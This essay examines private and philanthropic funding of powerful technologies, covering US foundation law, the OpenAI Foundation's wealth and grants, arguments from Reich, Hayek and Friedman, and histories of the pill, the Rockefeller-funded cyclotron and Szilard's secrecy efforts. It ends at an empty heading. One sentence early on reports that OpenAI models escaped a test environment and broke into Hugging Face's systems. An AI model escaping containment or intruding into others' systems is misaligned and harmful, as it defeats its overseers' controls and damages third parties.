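# Private and Philanthropic Funding of Powerful Technology: Good Intentions, Concentrated Power and Governance

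## How private money pays for powerful technology

Governments and companies pay for most scientific research, but wealthy individuals and charitable foundations have paid for part of it for more than a century. Some of that money goes to technologies that could change almost everyone's life, or do great harm. The donors usually say they are acting for the common good, and many plainly believe it. Do their good intentions protect the public?

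In *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary*, McKey (2025) recounts that the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller asked the US Congress to charter his foundation in 1910. Politicians and civic leaders feared that so much private power in one institution would undermine democracy, and Congress turned him down. New York State then granted the charter. The Rockefeller Foundation later played a leading part in eradicating hookworm in the American South and in launching the Green Revolution, which brought high-yield crops to poorer countries.

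A transformative technology is one that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, or cause harm on a similar scale. Nuclear physics has already produced one. Other candidates are engineering viruses and wild species, climate engineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by reflecting sunlight) and artificial intelligence. Funding for such a technology is concentrated when one person, family, foundation or small group provides enough of the money to decide whether and how anyone develops it.

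A funder's goodwill directly rules out only misuse (harmful use) by the funder, such as turning an AI system to political ends. Others could still misuse the technology. A developer could sell an AI system to a customer known to be dangerous, a state could take over a civilian research programme for its army, and a terrorist could copy a published method for making a virus spread faster. Harm can also come from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate structure, describes the episode at length and gives no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in.

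### Ways of holding and spending the money

The simplest arrangement is a direct gift. The donor gives money to a university, laboratory or charity, and the recipient decides how to spend it unless the two have agreed on conditions.

Donors who want to give over many years often set up a private foundation, which in US tax law is a charity that usually has a single source of funds. The donor can sit on its board and choose the other members. In return for tax relief, the foundation must pay out about 5% of its assets a year, accept limits on dealings with insiders and publish some information. McKey counts more than 100,000 such foundations in the United States in 2021, with over $1.2 trillion in assets and more than $90 billion in grants.

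A public charity is exempt from those stricter rules, usually because many people support it or because of the kind of work it does, as with a hospital or a university. Some organizations called foundations are legally public charities, including the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Ellen Aprill explains how it continues to qualify as one in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* The nonprofit filed its 2024 accounts, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, on a form that private foundations do not use. Because it is a public charity, the 5% rule does not apply to it.

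With a donor-advised fund, the donor pays into an account at a public charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later advises the charity on where to send the money. The charity owns the money and may refuse the advice, though it seldom does. The fund does not have to make grants in any given year.

Some of the richest donors now give through companies instead of charities. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, uses a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary private company that can make grants, buy shares and pay for political campaigns from the same funds. The owner gives up some tax advantages but gains flexibility and privacy.

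An equity investment buys part ownership of a company and may make the funder richer. It belongs on the list because funders often describe it in charitable terms. According to McKey, Elon Musk regards building companies such as SpaceX as his real philanthropic work, and in a 2022 disclosure he reported spending one hour a week on his foundation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic". The same person can also make both gifts and investments. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the investor Peter Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's founder introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, a start-up that aimed to build human-level AI, and Thiel became its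 first investor. DeepMind is now part of Google.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company that takes investors' money and seeks profit, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. A charity can control a PBC. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, and the two have the same mission. Outside investors also own shares in the company.

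The table shows who decides in each case and who can object that the money is going to the wrong purpose. The attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer, enforces charities' purposes on the public's behalf.

| Form | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | The donor picks the recipient; the recipient spends the money, within any agreed conditions | The donor, in some cases, if the recipient breaks a condition; the attorney general, if the recipient is a charity |
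| Private foundation | The board, often the donor with relatives and advisers | The tax authority and the attorney general |
| Public charity | The board | The tax authority and the attorney general; donors, by giving elsewhere |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsoring charity in law, the donor for most practical purposes | The sponsoring charity, by refusing the advice; the tax authority and the attorney general |
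| LLC | The owner or owners | Co-owners, if there are any |
| Equity investment | The company's directors; large investors may bargain for board seats or vetoes | Other shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | The directors, who must weigh profit against the stated benefit | Shareholders, in Delaware only those with a large enough stake |

All of these bodies must obey general laws on fraud, safety and weapons, and a court can act when one breaks such a law. Apart from that, the right-hand column does not include the people a technology would affect. At most, an official may object on their behalf, but not in the case of an LLC or an ordinary investment.

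### How much money there is

The OpenAI Foundation has the most conspicuous fortune in the field. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI's business and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Even on an earlier estimate of $130 billion, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) ranked it the largest nonprofit in the United States. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion. Most of this wealth exists on paper. It rises and falls with the price of one company, and the Foundation must sell shares or borrow against them before it can give the money away as cash.

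The OpenAI Foundation's grants came to about $41 million in 2025, or roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it held at the end of the year. Almost all of that was a single round of $40.5 million for 208 community organisations, which OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) describes as unrestricted support. The ratio is somewhat unfair to the Foundation, since the restructuring that gave it its stake in OpenAI closed only in late October. In 2024 OpenAI made $7.5 million in grants.

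The Foundation then made much larger promises. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, the economic effects of AI, community programmes and "AI resilience", or preparation for the new dangers that more capable systems bring. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) counts part of this towards an earlier commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. OpenAI had declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timetable for the $25 billion, which would take 25 years to spend at $1 billion a year. In May the Foundation pledged an initial $250 million to soften AI's effects on workers and economies (Quartz, 2026). In October it named 163 nonprofits that would share another $50 million, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The Foundation counts at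 least the $50 million as part of the $1 billion, so these sums should not be added together.

Not For Private Gain objects that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth, when a private foundation would have to pay out 5%. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of the Foundation's $200 billion would be $10 billion a year. But the rule does not apply to public charities, and $1 billion is a minimum that the Foundation set in its first months of serious grant-making. It may matter more that outsiders have no fixed percentage they can use to make the Foundation give faster.

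The Gates Foundation also plans to spend an average of about $10 billion a year, though actual budgets will vary. In 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would give away $200 billion over two decades and close by 2045. The OpenAI Foundation is now similar in size on paper, but the grants it paid out in 2025 were about 1/240 of the Gates Foundation's planned annual average.

Even the largest private funders spend about as much as a major US science agency, or less. For the 2024 fiscal year, the National Science Foundation, which supports basic research across most fields, had about $9 billion, and the National Institutes of Health, which pays for medical research, had about $47 billion. The Gates Foundation's planned spending is slightly more than the National Science Foundation's budget and about a fifth of the National Institutes of Health's. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion is around a ninth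 of the National Science Foundation's budget.

National totals are a poor measure of influence over a particular technology. A few million dollars can set the direction of a field that has hardly any other money, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its handful of early donors illustrate. According to Campos and Schiff, much of the vocabulary that researchers and officials now use to discuss the dangers of AI came from that institute and a small research centre in Oxford. Grant totals also leave out the influence a funder has through owning or controlling a company. The OpenAI Foundation has a say over OpenAI's technology because it can appoint the directors of OpenAI's business, and it would have the same power if it had made no grants.

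### The argument from good intentions

Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, gave the classic defence of private giving in his 1889 essay "The Gospel of Wealth". He argued that the rich man should act as "agent and trustee for his poorer brethren" and bring them his "superior wisdom". McKey finds the paternalism embarrassing today, but the underlying idea has lasted. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or outdo people at any intellectual task) benefits all of humanity. Anyone reassured by such a statement is relying on something like Carnegie's view.

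Put plainly, the argument from good intentions holds that a technology is safe in a funder's hands because the funder means well, so that the public can leave the decisions to the funder. As it stands this does not follow. It needs four further premises:

- *Control:* the funder can steer how the technology is used.
- *Persistence:* the funder will go on meaning well.
- *Judgement:* the funder will judge correctly what is good.
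- *Standing:* the funder has the right to decide for others.

Suppose that a retired shipowner visits a malaria ward and decides to end the disease. To wipe out one species of mosquito, she pays a laboratory to develop a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. She wants nothing for herself. We can then suppose that each of these assumptions is false, one at a time.

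If the shipowner lacks control, a researcher leaves with the method, and a government adapts it to attack a neighbouring country's crops by targeting the insects that pollinate them. If her intentions don't persist, she loses most of her fortune fifteen years later and sells the rights to a firm she would once have refused. If she lacks judgement, she stays in charge and still means well but trusts a bad forecast, and a more dangerous mosquito replaces the first. If she lacks standing, the release goes as planned and malaria falls, but the people of three countries learn afterwards that a stranger has altered the land they live on without asking them.

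Nobody falls ill in that last version, and some people will see no failure in it. They are right if the argument is meant only to predict good results, since control, persistence and judgement are enough for that. But funders and their defenders usually also want it to show that other people should accept the funder's decision, and a good result does not show that the funder had the right to make that decision.

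The argument holds only if all of its premises are true, so modest doubts about each add up. If the shipowner has a 90% chance of satisfying each of control, persistence and judgement, and the chances are independent, the probability that she satisfies all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The chances are probably not independent, since the same money trouble could weaken her resolve and make her lose control of the laboratory. In that case the combined probability would be somewhat higher, but no more than 90%.

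The argument fails if one of its premises is false, even if nobody has shown that the technology will do harm. For example, the stolen method might not work, or the neighbouring states might have a treaty and inspectors to enforce it. A law against releasing a gene drive without the consent of every affected country would partly protect those countries, whatever the shipowner's motives.

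## The case for letting a few private funders act alone

Someone who rejects the argument from good intentions can still want private funders to be free to act. Governments and companies leave some worthwhile things undone, and people with enough money can do them without asking voters or customers first. Even if funders aren't unusually good or wise, the case holds as long as some of them pay for valuable work that nobody else would support, and the gains outweigh the harm from those who choose badly.

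### Public goods that most voters don't want

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, makes two arguments of this kind in an essay for Boston Review. One, which he calls the pluralism argument, concerns public goods, things like clean air or basic science that everyone can enjoy once anyone can. Companies supply too little of them because it is hard to make people pay. A government can fund them through taxes, but politicians need majorities, so in the standard model they spend what the median voter wants. That is the voter in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want the government to spend.

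Suppose five voters are deciding how much each should pay towards research on a rare disease. Their preferred amounts are $0, $0, $10, $40 and $100. The $10 proposal wins, because three of the five prefer it to anything higher and three prefer it to anything lower. The two who wanted more lose the vote, though they may have had excellent reasons, but if they can add their own money, the extra research still gets done.

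Foundations do the same on a larger scale. They don't need customers or votes, so they can pay for things that only a minority values. Because donors differ, the public goods they support will differ too. Other taxpayers bear part of the cost, since donors get tax relief. Reich cites an estimate that tax breaks for charitable giving cost the US Treasury $53.7 billion in 2011.

Reich himself has doubts about this argument. Ordinary gifts to charities might produce enough variety without foundations, and the variety that foundations add will reflect the tastes of the rich. He still thinks a counterweight to government may be better than none, even if it favours the wealthy. A reply to him, Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, questions whether governments neglect the views of the rich. That is a good objection where donors and officials already want the same things, but it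 has less force for a cause that officials would avoid.

### Patrons for unpopular ideas

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a majority can act only on opinions it already holds, so somebody else has to pay for the long campaign that changes its mind. His examples included the abolition of slavery and prison reform, which lonely pioneers had supported with their lives and fortunes. He thought that if there were no better way to create independent patrons, there would be a strong case for giving fortunes at random to one person in a hundred or a thousand. He considered inheritance a better method than a lottery, but his argument relies more on patrons having varied views than on their being wise.

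Milton Friedman, also an economist, applied the idea to political dissent. According to *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1981), radical movements in capitalist countries have always relied on a few wealthy backers, as Karl Marx did on Friedrich Engels, a businessman. Someone with a "crazy" idea has to persuade only a few of the many people who could afford to help. In a socialist state, most of the rich would be senior officials or their favourites, so a dissenter would in effect be asking the government to fund opposition to itself.

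A project is much more likely to find funding when it has many possible backers. If each has a 1% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* backers agrees is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% with five backers and 95% with 300. Real donors share advisers and follow fashions, so extra donors help less than this suggests. The formula also leaves out the quality of the idea, and more potential donors make it easier to fund a reckless experiment as well as a neglected medicine.

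The contraceptive pill is a good case for Hayek and Friedman. Jonathan Eig, who wrote a history of the pill, told the Boston broadcaster GBH (2016) that the campaigner Margaret Sanger had been looking since the 1910s for a scientist willing to work on birth control. In 1950 she met Gregory Pincus, an expert on mammalian reproduction whose eccentric research had pushed him to the edge of his profession, according to ABA Journal's *May 9, 1960*. Harvard had dismissed him, and he was scraping by in a small laboratory in Worcester, Massachusetts.

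The money came from Katharine McCormick, an old ally of Sanger's. Ms. Magazine's *The Forgotten Mother of the Contraceptive Pill* (2025) describes how she smuggled diaphragms into the United States for Sanger's clinics, sewn into the linings of her coats. For years, though, she limited her large gifts to causes her husband's family approved of, such as research on schizophrenia. When he died in 1947, she gained control of $15 million, according to PBS. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, settling the estate took another five years, and Sanger introduced her to Pincus in 1953. Planned Parenthood, which Sanger had founded, had little interest in research at the time, so McCormick paid for the research herself. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the pill on May 9, 1960, seven years after she met Pincus.

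It is hard to see who else would have paid Pincus in 1953. But another private funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, had also supported the science behind the pill. In 1931 it started a programme on reproductive biology, with more than $1 million for a national committee on sex research and another $1 million for five universities to study reproductive hormones. The foundation credits this work with leading to better contraceptives. Without McCormick, somebody might still have developed a pill by another route, though nobody can say how much later. Her independence also did nothing to protect the people on whom researchers tested early versions. Ms. Magazine, which otherwise admires her, calls those trials "profoundly inhumane and exploitative".

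Money from outside a state can be even more valuable when that state persecutes its citizens. After the Nazis came to power, Jewish and left-wing scientists fled Germany and much of the rest of Europe. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Rheinberger, 2012) describes how the Rockefeller Foundation helped many of them settle elsewhere. Several founders of molecular biology, the study of life at the level of molecules such as DNA, were émigrés. One of them, the Berlin physicist Max Delbrück, went to the California Institute of Technology on a Rockefeller fellowship.

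Some critics of Reich think that thousands of small donors could pool their money to do such things, without giving any one person so much power. But Friedman argued that anyone who wants money from many people has to persuade them first, and supporters of an unpopular idea need money before they can start persuading. The March of Dimes collected small gifts from millions of Americans and paid for Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine, but nearly everyone already feared polio. Sanger had no comparable public support for contraceptive research. Online fundraising has weakened Friedman's argument, since a few thousand enthusiasts can now find one another anywhere in the world. Pooling is a real alternative when an experiment is risky but its aim is popular, though it is much less promising when most people dislike the aim.

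### Bets that take decades

Reich thinks the discovery argument is the stronger of his two arguments. Companies have to show investors results every few months, and politicians have to show voters results before the next election. A foundation with its own endowment can spend twenty years on something that will probably fail. A government or company can take over and expand the experiment if it works, and if it doesn't, it ends and others may learn from it. Reich's list of successes includes public libraries, Pell Grants for American college students and the 911 emergency number.

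The handover from private funders to government gives the public some control. Andrew Carnegie could stimulate interest in libraries, but state and local governments had to decide whether to keep paying for them. A transformative technology may take effect before anyone can make that decision. A failed preschool programme stops when the money runs out, but a gene drive that kills the wrong insects keeps spreading. Reich was writing mainly about social policy, and his argument applies to dangerous technology only while someone can still stop the experiment.

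People often cite molecular biology as a long-term bet that succeeded. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme in 1932. Until then the Rockefeller charities had given the physical sciences nearly four times as much as biology. Weaver persuaded the trustees to shift the emphasis to biology and fund research that used the tools of physics and chemistry to study living things. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, his grants supported Linus Pauling's work on chemical bonds and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's on how genes govern metabolism. Weaver named the new field "molecular biology" in 1938.

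The blog FreakTakes calls Weaver the best scientific philanthropist of all time and urges the OpenAI Foundation to copy him. It says that about 80% of his budget went to molecular biology for some two decades. Weaver's own accounts, in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* (1958), show $88.3 million for the whole programme between 1932 and the end of 1958. Experimental biology received $48.9 million, and agriculture received 32.4% of the total. Without agriculture, experimental biology's share is about 82%, close to the blog's figure, but that category also covered physiology, embryology and ecology, and nearly half of its money was basic support. Weaver certainly concentrated on biology, but less on molecular biology than the blog suggests.

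FreakTakes also counts 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology by 1965, 15 of which went to people the foundation had funded, on average about twenty years earlier. This shows that Weaver's staff backed able scientists early, but not what those scientists would have done without the grants, or how many other grantees achieved little. Weaver, more careful than his admirers, called each grant "an experiment without a control" and pointed out that foundation money was often a small part of a scientist's support.

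Historians differ over how much credit the foundation deserves. Rheinberger gives it a vital role in the early years, but he also describes important centres elsewhere. Francis Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge, England, where the Medical Research Council, a state funder, had a unit for this kind of research. Some other historians grant that Rockefeller money sped up the use of molecular methods in biology but deny that it directly built the discipline. The early grants probably did speed up the field's development, but the evidence doesn't show that Weaver created it.

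The end of the programme fits Reich's account well. After the Second World War, US federal agencies made large sums available for biology, and the foundation cut back parts of its American programme. Weaver urged it to move into agriculture. His accounts imply that the foundation spent about $28.6 million on agriculture in the seventeen years to the end of 1958. This work led to the Green Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, with its high-yielding new varieties of wheat and rice.

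People still argue about the harms. The new varieties did best with fertilizer and reliable water, so critics say that farmers who already had land, credit and irrigation gained most. They also blame the new methods for polluted water, falling water tables and the loss of local crop varieties. Defenders reply that without the higher yields more people would have gone hungry, or farmers would have ploughed up more forest and grassland. Both arguments have merit, but the foundation was not solely responsible for the benefits or the damage, because governments promoted the seeds and subsidized fertilizer and irrigation. The foundation ran the experiment and governments expanded it, as Reich recommends, but this did not prevent the harm.

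When the foundation returned to rice research in 1984, it wanted more nutritious food with less environmental damage. Nobody had yet found a DNA marker for rice, but the foundation's grantees had a DNA map by 1988. The programme ran until 2000, longer than most politicians could have promised to support one crop, and more than 700 scientists from about 30 countries took part.

All these cases share a weakness as evidence. People remember the pill and the Green Revolution because they changed the world, and forget the foundation programmes that came to nothing. A fair estimate of how well private funders choose projects would need a list of everything they paid for. Answering to nobody allows a foundation to take risks but doesn't require it to, and Reich doesn't claim that most foundations live up to his argument. He cites Waldemar Nielsen, a prominent writer on philanthropy, who thought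 foundations more often trailed change than led it.

### Patient money and scientific breakthroughs

One way around this problem is to compare scientists who have patient funding with similar scientists who don't. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) does this for scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit. The institute usually appoints investigators for five years at a time and lets them change direction when an idea fails. The first review is lenient, and those who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasts three years and pays for a particular project.

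The study compared 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still needed other grants, mainly from the NIH. The investigators already had better records, averaging 8.5 papers each among the most-cited 1%, against 3.7 for the prize winners.

To make the groups comparable, the study estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, career stage and type of laboratory. It dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, leaving 417. It then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled investigators, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

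| Outcome | Estimated effect of a Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 55% more |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | 97% more |
| "Flops", papers with less impact than any the scientist had published before appointment | 35% more |

The investigators had more failures as well as more successes, which suggests that they took bigger risks. If the institute had simply picked rising stars, one would expect more successes but not more failures. They also moved into newer topics. Their output pulled ahead only four or five years after appointment, by which time a typical NIH grant would already have come up for renewal.

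The statistics can't rule out the possibility that the institute's judges were good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. The investigators also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists did. Some of the effect may therefore come from extra money rather than the institute's patience.

The study is even weaker as evidence for private donors. The prizes in the comparison group also came from private charities. No donor chose the research either, since Howard Hughes had died in 1976 and panels of eminent scientists selected the investigators. Azoulay and colleagues compared two sets of funding terms, and a public agency could in principle offer the more patient one.

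They do see obstacles to the NIH adopting the institute's model. The NIH has to spread its money across many institutions, including less famous ones, and projects may be easier to defend to Congress than a bet on a person. The institute's detailed reviews also take a lot of leading scientists' time, so the model might not work as well on a much larger scale. For these reasons, the researchers say their results are not a criticism of the NIH.

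Private funders may find it easier to be patient, but public money has also paid for long shots. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He spent most of his NIH grant on it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting method. Even FreakTakes recommends J.C.R. Licklider as another hero for research funders, and he made his name funding research at ARPA, the US military's research agency.

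### How many funders the arguments need

The pluralism argument and the case for unpopular ideas are both reasons to have many independent funders. The OpenAI Foundation, with its stake of about $200 billion, adds only one. The same money could endow 4,000 foundations with $50 million each.

The discovery argument depends more on a foundation's size. Reich notes that foundations with less than $1 million in assets almost never give away more than $50,000 a year, which won't pay for a serious experiment. He suggests a minimum of perhaps $10 million or $50 million to set up a foundation. Starting a scientific field takes more money. When Weaver arrived, his division had about $2 million a year, or around $50 million in today's prices. To match that, a foundation that paid out 5% of its assets annually would need an endowment of about $1 billion, or 0.5% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

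A few projects, such as training a leading AI model, cost far more than a $1 billion foundation could afford, so a larger funder has an advantage. But the discovery argument is about experiments that markets avoid, and investors already put a lot of money into AI. The argument therefore gives little support for having a giant private funder train AI models. It better supports funding long-term research that no company expects to profit from.

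The Boston Review reply to Reich proposes a way to have variety without relying on the rich. The government would cut the tax breaks for foundations and use the money for a contest open to anyone, with grants of perhaps $10 million or $50 million. Juries or a lottery would choose the winners. Friedman had considered a government fund for dissenters and asked how officials would choose among all the people who wanted the money. With a lottery, officials wouldn't have to choose, but a government could still close the fund, so people it wanted to silence would need money from somewhere else.

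## What happens to the funder's control after the money is given

Katharine McCormick funded research to develop a contraceptive pill, and the research produced one. The argument from good intentions holds only if funders can reliably get the results they intend, because it assumes they can steer how people use the technology they pay for. But the money pays for equipment and researchers, the researchers produce knowledge that spreads, and other people decide how to use it.

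### A machine for physics and medicine

Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at the University of California in Berkeley, invented the cyclotron, which uses a large magnet to whirl charged particles in widening circles until they are fast enough to break up atoms. The Rockefeller Archive Center records that the Rockefeller Foundation gave the university $80,000 in 1938 and 1939 for a cyclotron with a 60-inch magnet. In April 1940 it granted $1,150,000 for a 184-inch machine. According to the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron*, two smaller donors added $75,000 and the university guaranteed $175,000. The foundation therefore supplied 82% of the $1.4 million building fund, enough to decide whether Lawrence could build the machine.

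In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1940* (1940), the foundation's president, Raymond Fosdick, called the project to build a larger cyclotron "an adventure in pure discovery". Smaller cyclotrons already made radioactive atoms that biologists could trace through a living body, and researchers were testing neutron beams on living tissue. The larger one would probe the atomic nucleus, which Fosdick noted holds nearly all of an atom's energy. He knew that people could use science for evil, but wrote that "the possibility of misuse is not an argument for no use at all".

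After the war, Fosdick wrote in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1945* (1945) that "no one was thinking of an atomic bomb" when the foundation made its grants to nuclear physicists. That may be true of its fellowships in the 1920s, but it is too strong for April 1940. By then, physicists had known for over a year that splitting uranium might start an explosive chain reaction, and the popular press had covered the idea. Lawrence guessed that his new machine might unlock a "vast storehouse of nuclear energy", according to *Deflecting Physics for War*, a history of his laboratory. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that Lawrence had probably heard in April 1939 of a plan among physicists to keep such work quiet.

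The foundation was also well placed to ask questions. Its trustees included Robert Sproul, the university's president, and Karl Compton. The Department of Energy's *Berkeley Meeting*, a photograph taken five days before the trustees voted, shows Compton with Lawrence and four other men at a discussion about the cyclotron. None of this shows that the trustees expected a bomb. The possibility was publicly known, but several leading physicists still thought it unlikely.

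### How the magnet helped to make a bomb

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. The Hiroshima bomb needed the rarer uranium-235, which behaves the same way chemically but is about 1% lighter. Lawrence proposed to send a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms slightly more, so that a cup in the right place can collect them. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *The Calutron* puts the gap between the lighter and heavier atoms at a tenth of an inch, at best, for a path 37 inches across. Separating useful amounts would take a strong magnetic field over a large area, and Lawrence was already building a magnet that could produce one.

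According to Physics Today's *The uranium bomb, the calutron, and the space-charge problem*, Lawrence volunteered the magnet himself, so the government didn't have to seize it. He also asked Warren Weaver, who ran the foundation's natural science programme, for another $60,000 to finish it sooner. Weaver later recalled that he stopped Lawrence from explaining why, because he had already guessed and could speak freely as long as nobody gave him secret information. Weaver then told Fosdick what was going on. The trustees took the two men's word that the grant was essential and approved it without hearing the reason. The public explanation was that the money would pay for extra shifts on a machine that would make radioactive elements for medicine and biology.

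Weaver told this story in 1961, almost twenty years later. If he remembered correctly, Fosdick was wrong to describe the foundation's part in the bomb as "unwitting" in his 1945 report. The two officers understood the purpose of the second grant and wanted it to succeed, while the board that was legally responsible for the money did not know what it was for.

Workers finished the magnet in May 1942, and that summer Lawrence's team used it to separate the first significant amounts of uranium-235. The machine remained experimental, and the government built the production plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, using a magnet design the Berkeley team had developed from its experiments. By 1944 about 200 of the laboratory's staff had gone there. Nearly all the uranium-235 for the Hiroshima bomb passed through the Oak Ridge separators. By then the foundation's contribution was mostly what people had learned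 in Berkeley, which no donor could take back.

The foundation could have refused the $60,000, but the delay would probably have been short, because the government would have found the money to finish the magnet. In December 1941 a government committee had recommended $400,000 for Lawrence's separation work, according to the Department of Energy, and in 1943 the laboratory was spending more than $500,000 a month. When the Oak Ridge project ran short of copper, the general in charge took 14,700 tons of silver from a government vault to make magnet coils.

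Refusing the original $1,150,000 would have mattered more. Lawrence had tested his method on an older 37-inch cyclotron, but without the large magnet he might have needed months longer to show that it could work on a useful scale. But by refusing, the trustees would have given up the physics and medical research for fear of a weapon that many experts doubted.

In 1945 Lawrence told Fosdick that without the foundation there would have been no atomic bomb. He was exaggerating, since the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which is made in nuclear reactors without his magnet. He was more careful in a letter to Weaver, writing that the magnet had made it seem possible to separate enough uranium in time for the war.

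The foundation had even less control over the people it had supported. Twenty-three of the bomb project's leaders had trained on Rockefeller fellowships, including Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb. By 1940 people from Lawrence's laboratory had built or were running 24 of the world's 35 or so cyclotrons. Wakerling and Guthrie (1949) wrote in *Magnets and Magnetic Measuring Techniques* that the equipment and trained staff at Berkeley had made vigorous war work there "inevitable". "Inevitable" is too strong, since Lawrence had a choice, but his sponsors in New York had little to do with his decision.

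The news of Hiroshima left Fosdick with a "deeply troubled" conscience. Weaver thought that some country was bound to build the bomb and that the bomb had probably shortened the war. By the time they argued about it, neither man could affect what the government did. Lawrence finally ran the cyclotron in November 1946, and it did useful work in physics and some in medicine. But the laboratory still depended on money from the army's bomb project, according to the Online Archive of California, so the foundation was no longer its main patron.

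### Szilard's patent and his pact of silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried much harder to control what he started. In 1933 he worked out that a chain reaction could release the energy in atomic nuclei. He patented the idea to restrict it, and offered the patent to the British government, which could keep it secret. The War Office turned him down in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted a few months later, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

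Szilard's secret patent covered methods that would not have worked, because he hadn't yet found the right element. In December 1938, scientists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden discovered that neutrons can split uranium. They had not needed anything from his patent. Szilard, by then unemployed in New York, borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent radium and joined the experiments at Columbia University.

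He next proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships stop publishing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, answered "Nuts!" In March 1939 the Columbia group found that splitting uranium releases more neutrons, which might split more uranium, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the papers. A group in Washington and prominent British physicists also promised to cooperate. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had independently made the same discovery and already published it.

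Joliot refused to hold back the next result. His team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. They had also seen American news reports that seemed to give others credit for their discovery. According to Weart, the French paper of April 22 led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which then began supporting uranium research.

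Secrecy worked better the following year. Columbia asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough heavy water, the rare alternative. Weart says only that publication might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and the German project had other problems. In June 1940, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee was screening everything American physicists wrote about uranium.

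Researchers can't keep a dangerous result secret if they don't recognize the danger. Two of Lawrence's colleagues in Berkeley had already published an important clue in mid-June, the first step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't seen its connection with bombs.

Szilard wanted above all to keep the bomb from Hitler, and the secrecy may have helped. But the secrecy gave him no say over what the United States did with its own bomb. In July 1945 he organized a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan without first giving the Japanese a chance to surrender on published terms. The United States used the bomb a few weeks later.

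### Radar and rockets

Alfred Loomis used his Wall Street fortune to pay for a private physics laboratory at Tuxedo Park, near New York. In 1940 the laboratory turned to microwave radar, which detects ships and aircraft with very short radio waves. That autumn British scientists brought over a much more powerful source of microwaves, and Loomis helped set up a large government-funded laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop it. He closed his own laboratory but remained influential as chairman of the government's microwave committee. The armed forces decided how to use the radar, and because Loomis shared their aims, he had no reason to test how much control he still had.

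The Guggenheims, a family with a mining fortune, supported the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard. In 1930 Daniel Guggenheim agreed to give him $100,000 over four years, with the second half dependent on a review of Goddard's progress. Guggenheim died that year, and in 1932 the money stopped and Goddard went back to teaching. A Guggenheim foundation restarted the work in 1934. Goddard was secretive and took out many patents, but the German army was also funding rockets, and from 1944 it fired V-2 missiles at London and Antwerp. Historians disagree about how much German engineers learned from Goddard's publications, but the German program did not depend on the Guggenheims' money or permission.

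### What a funder can hold on to

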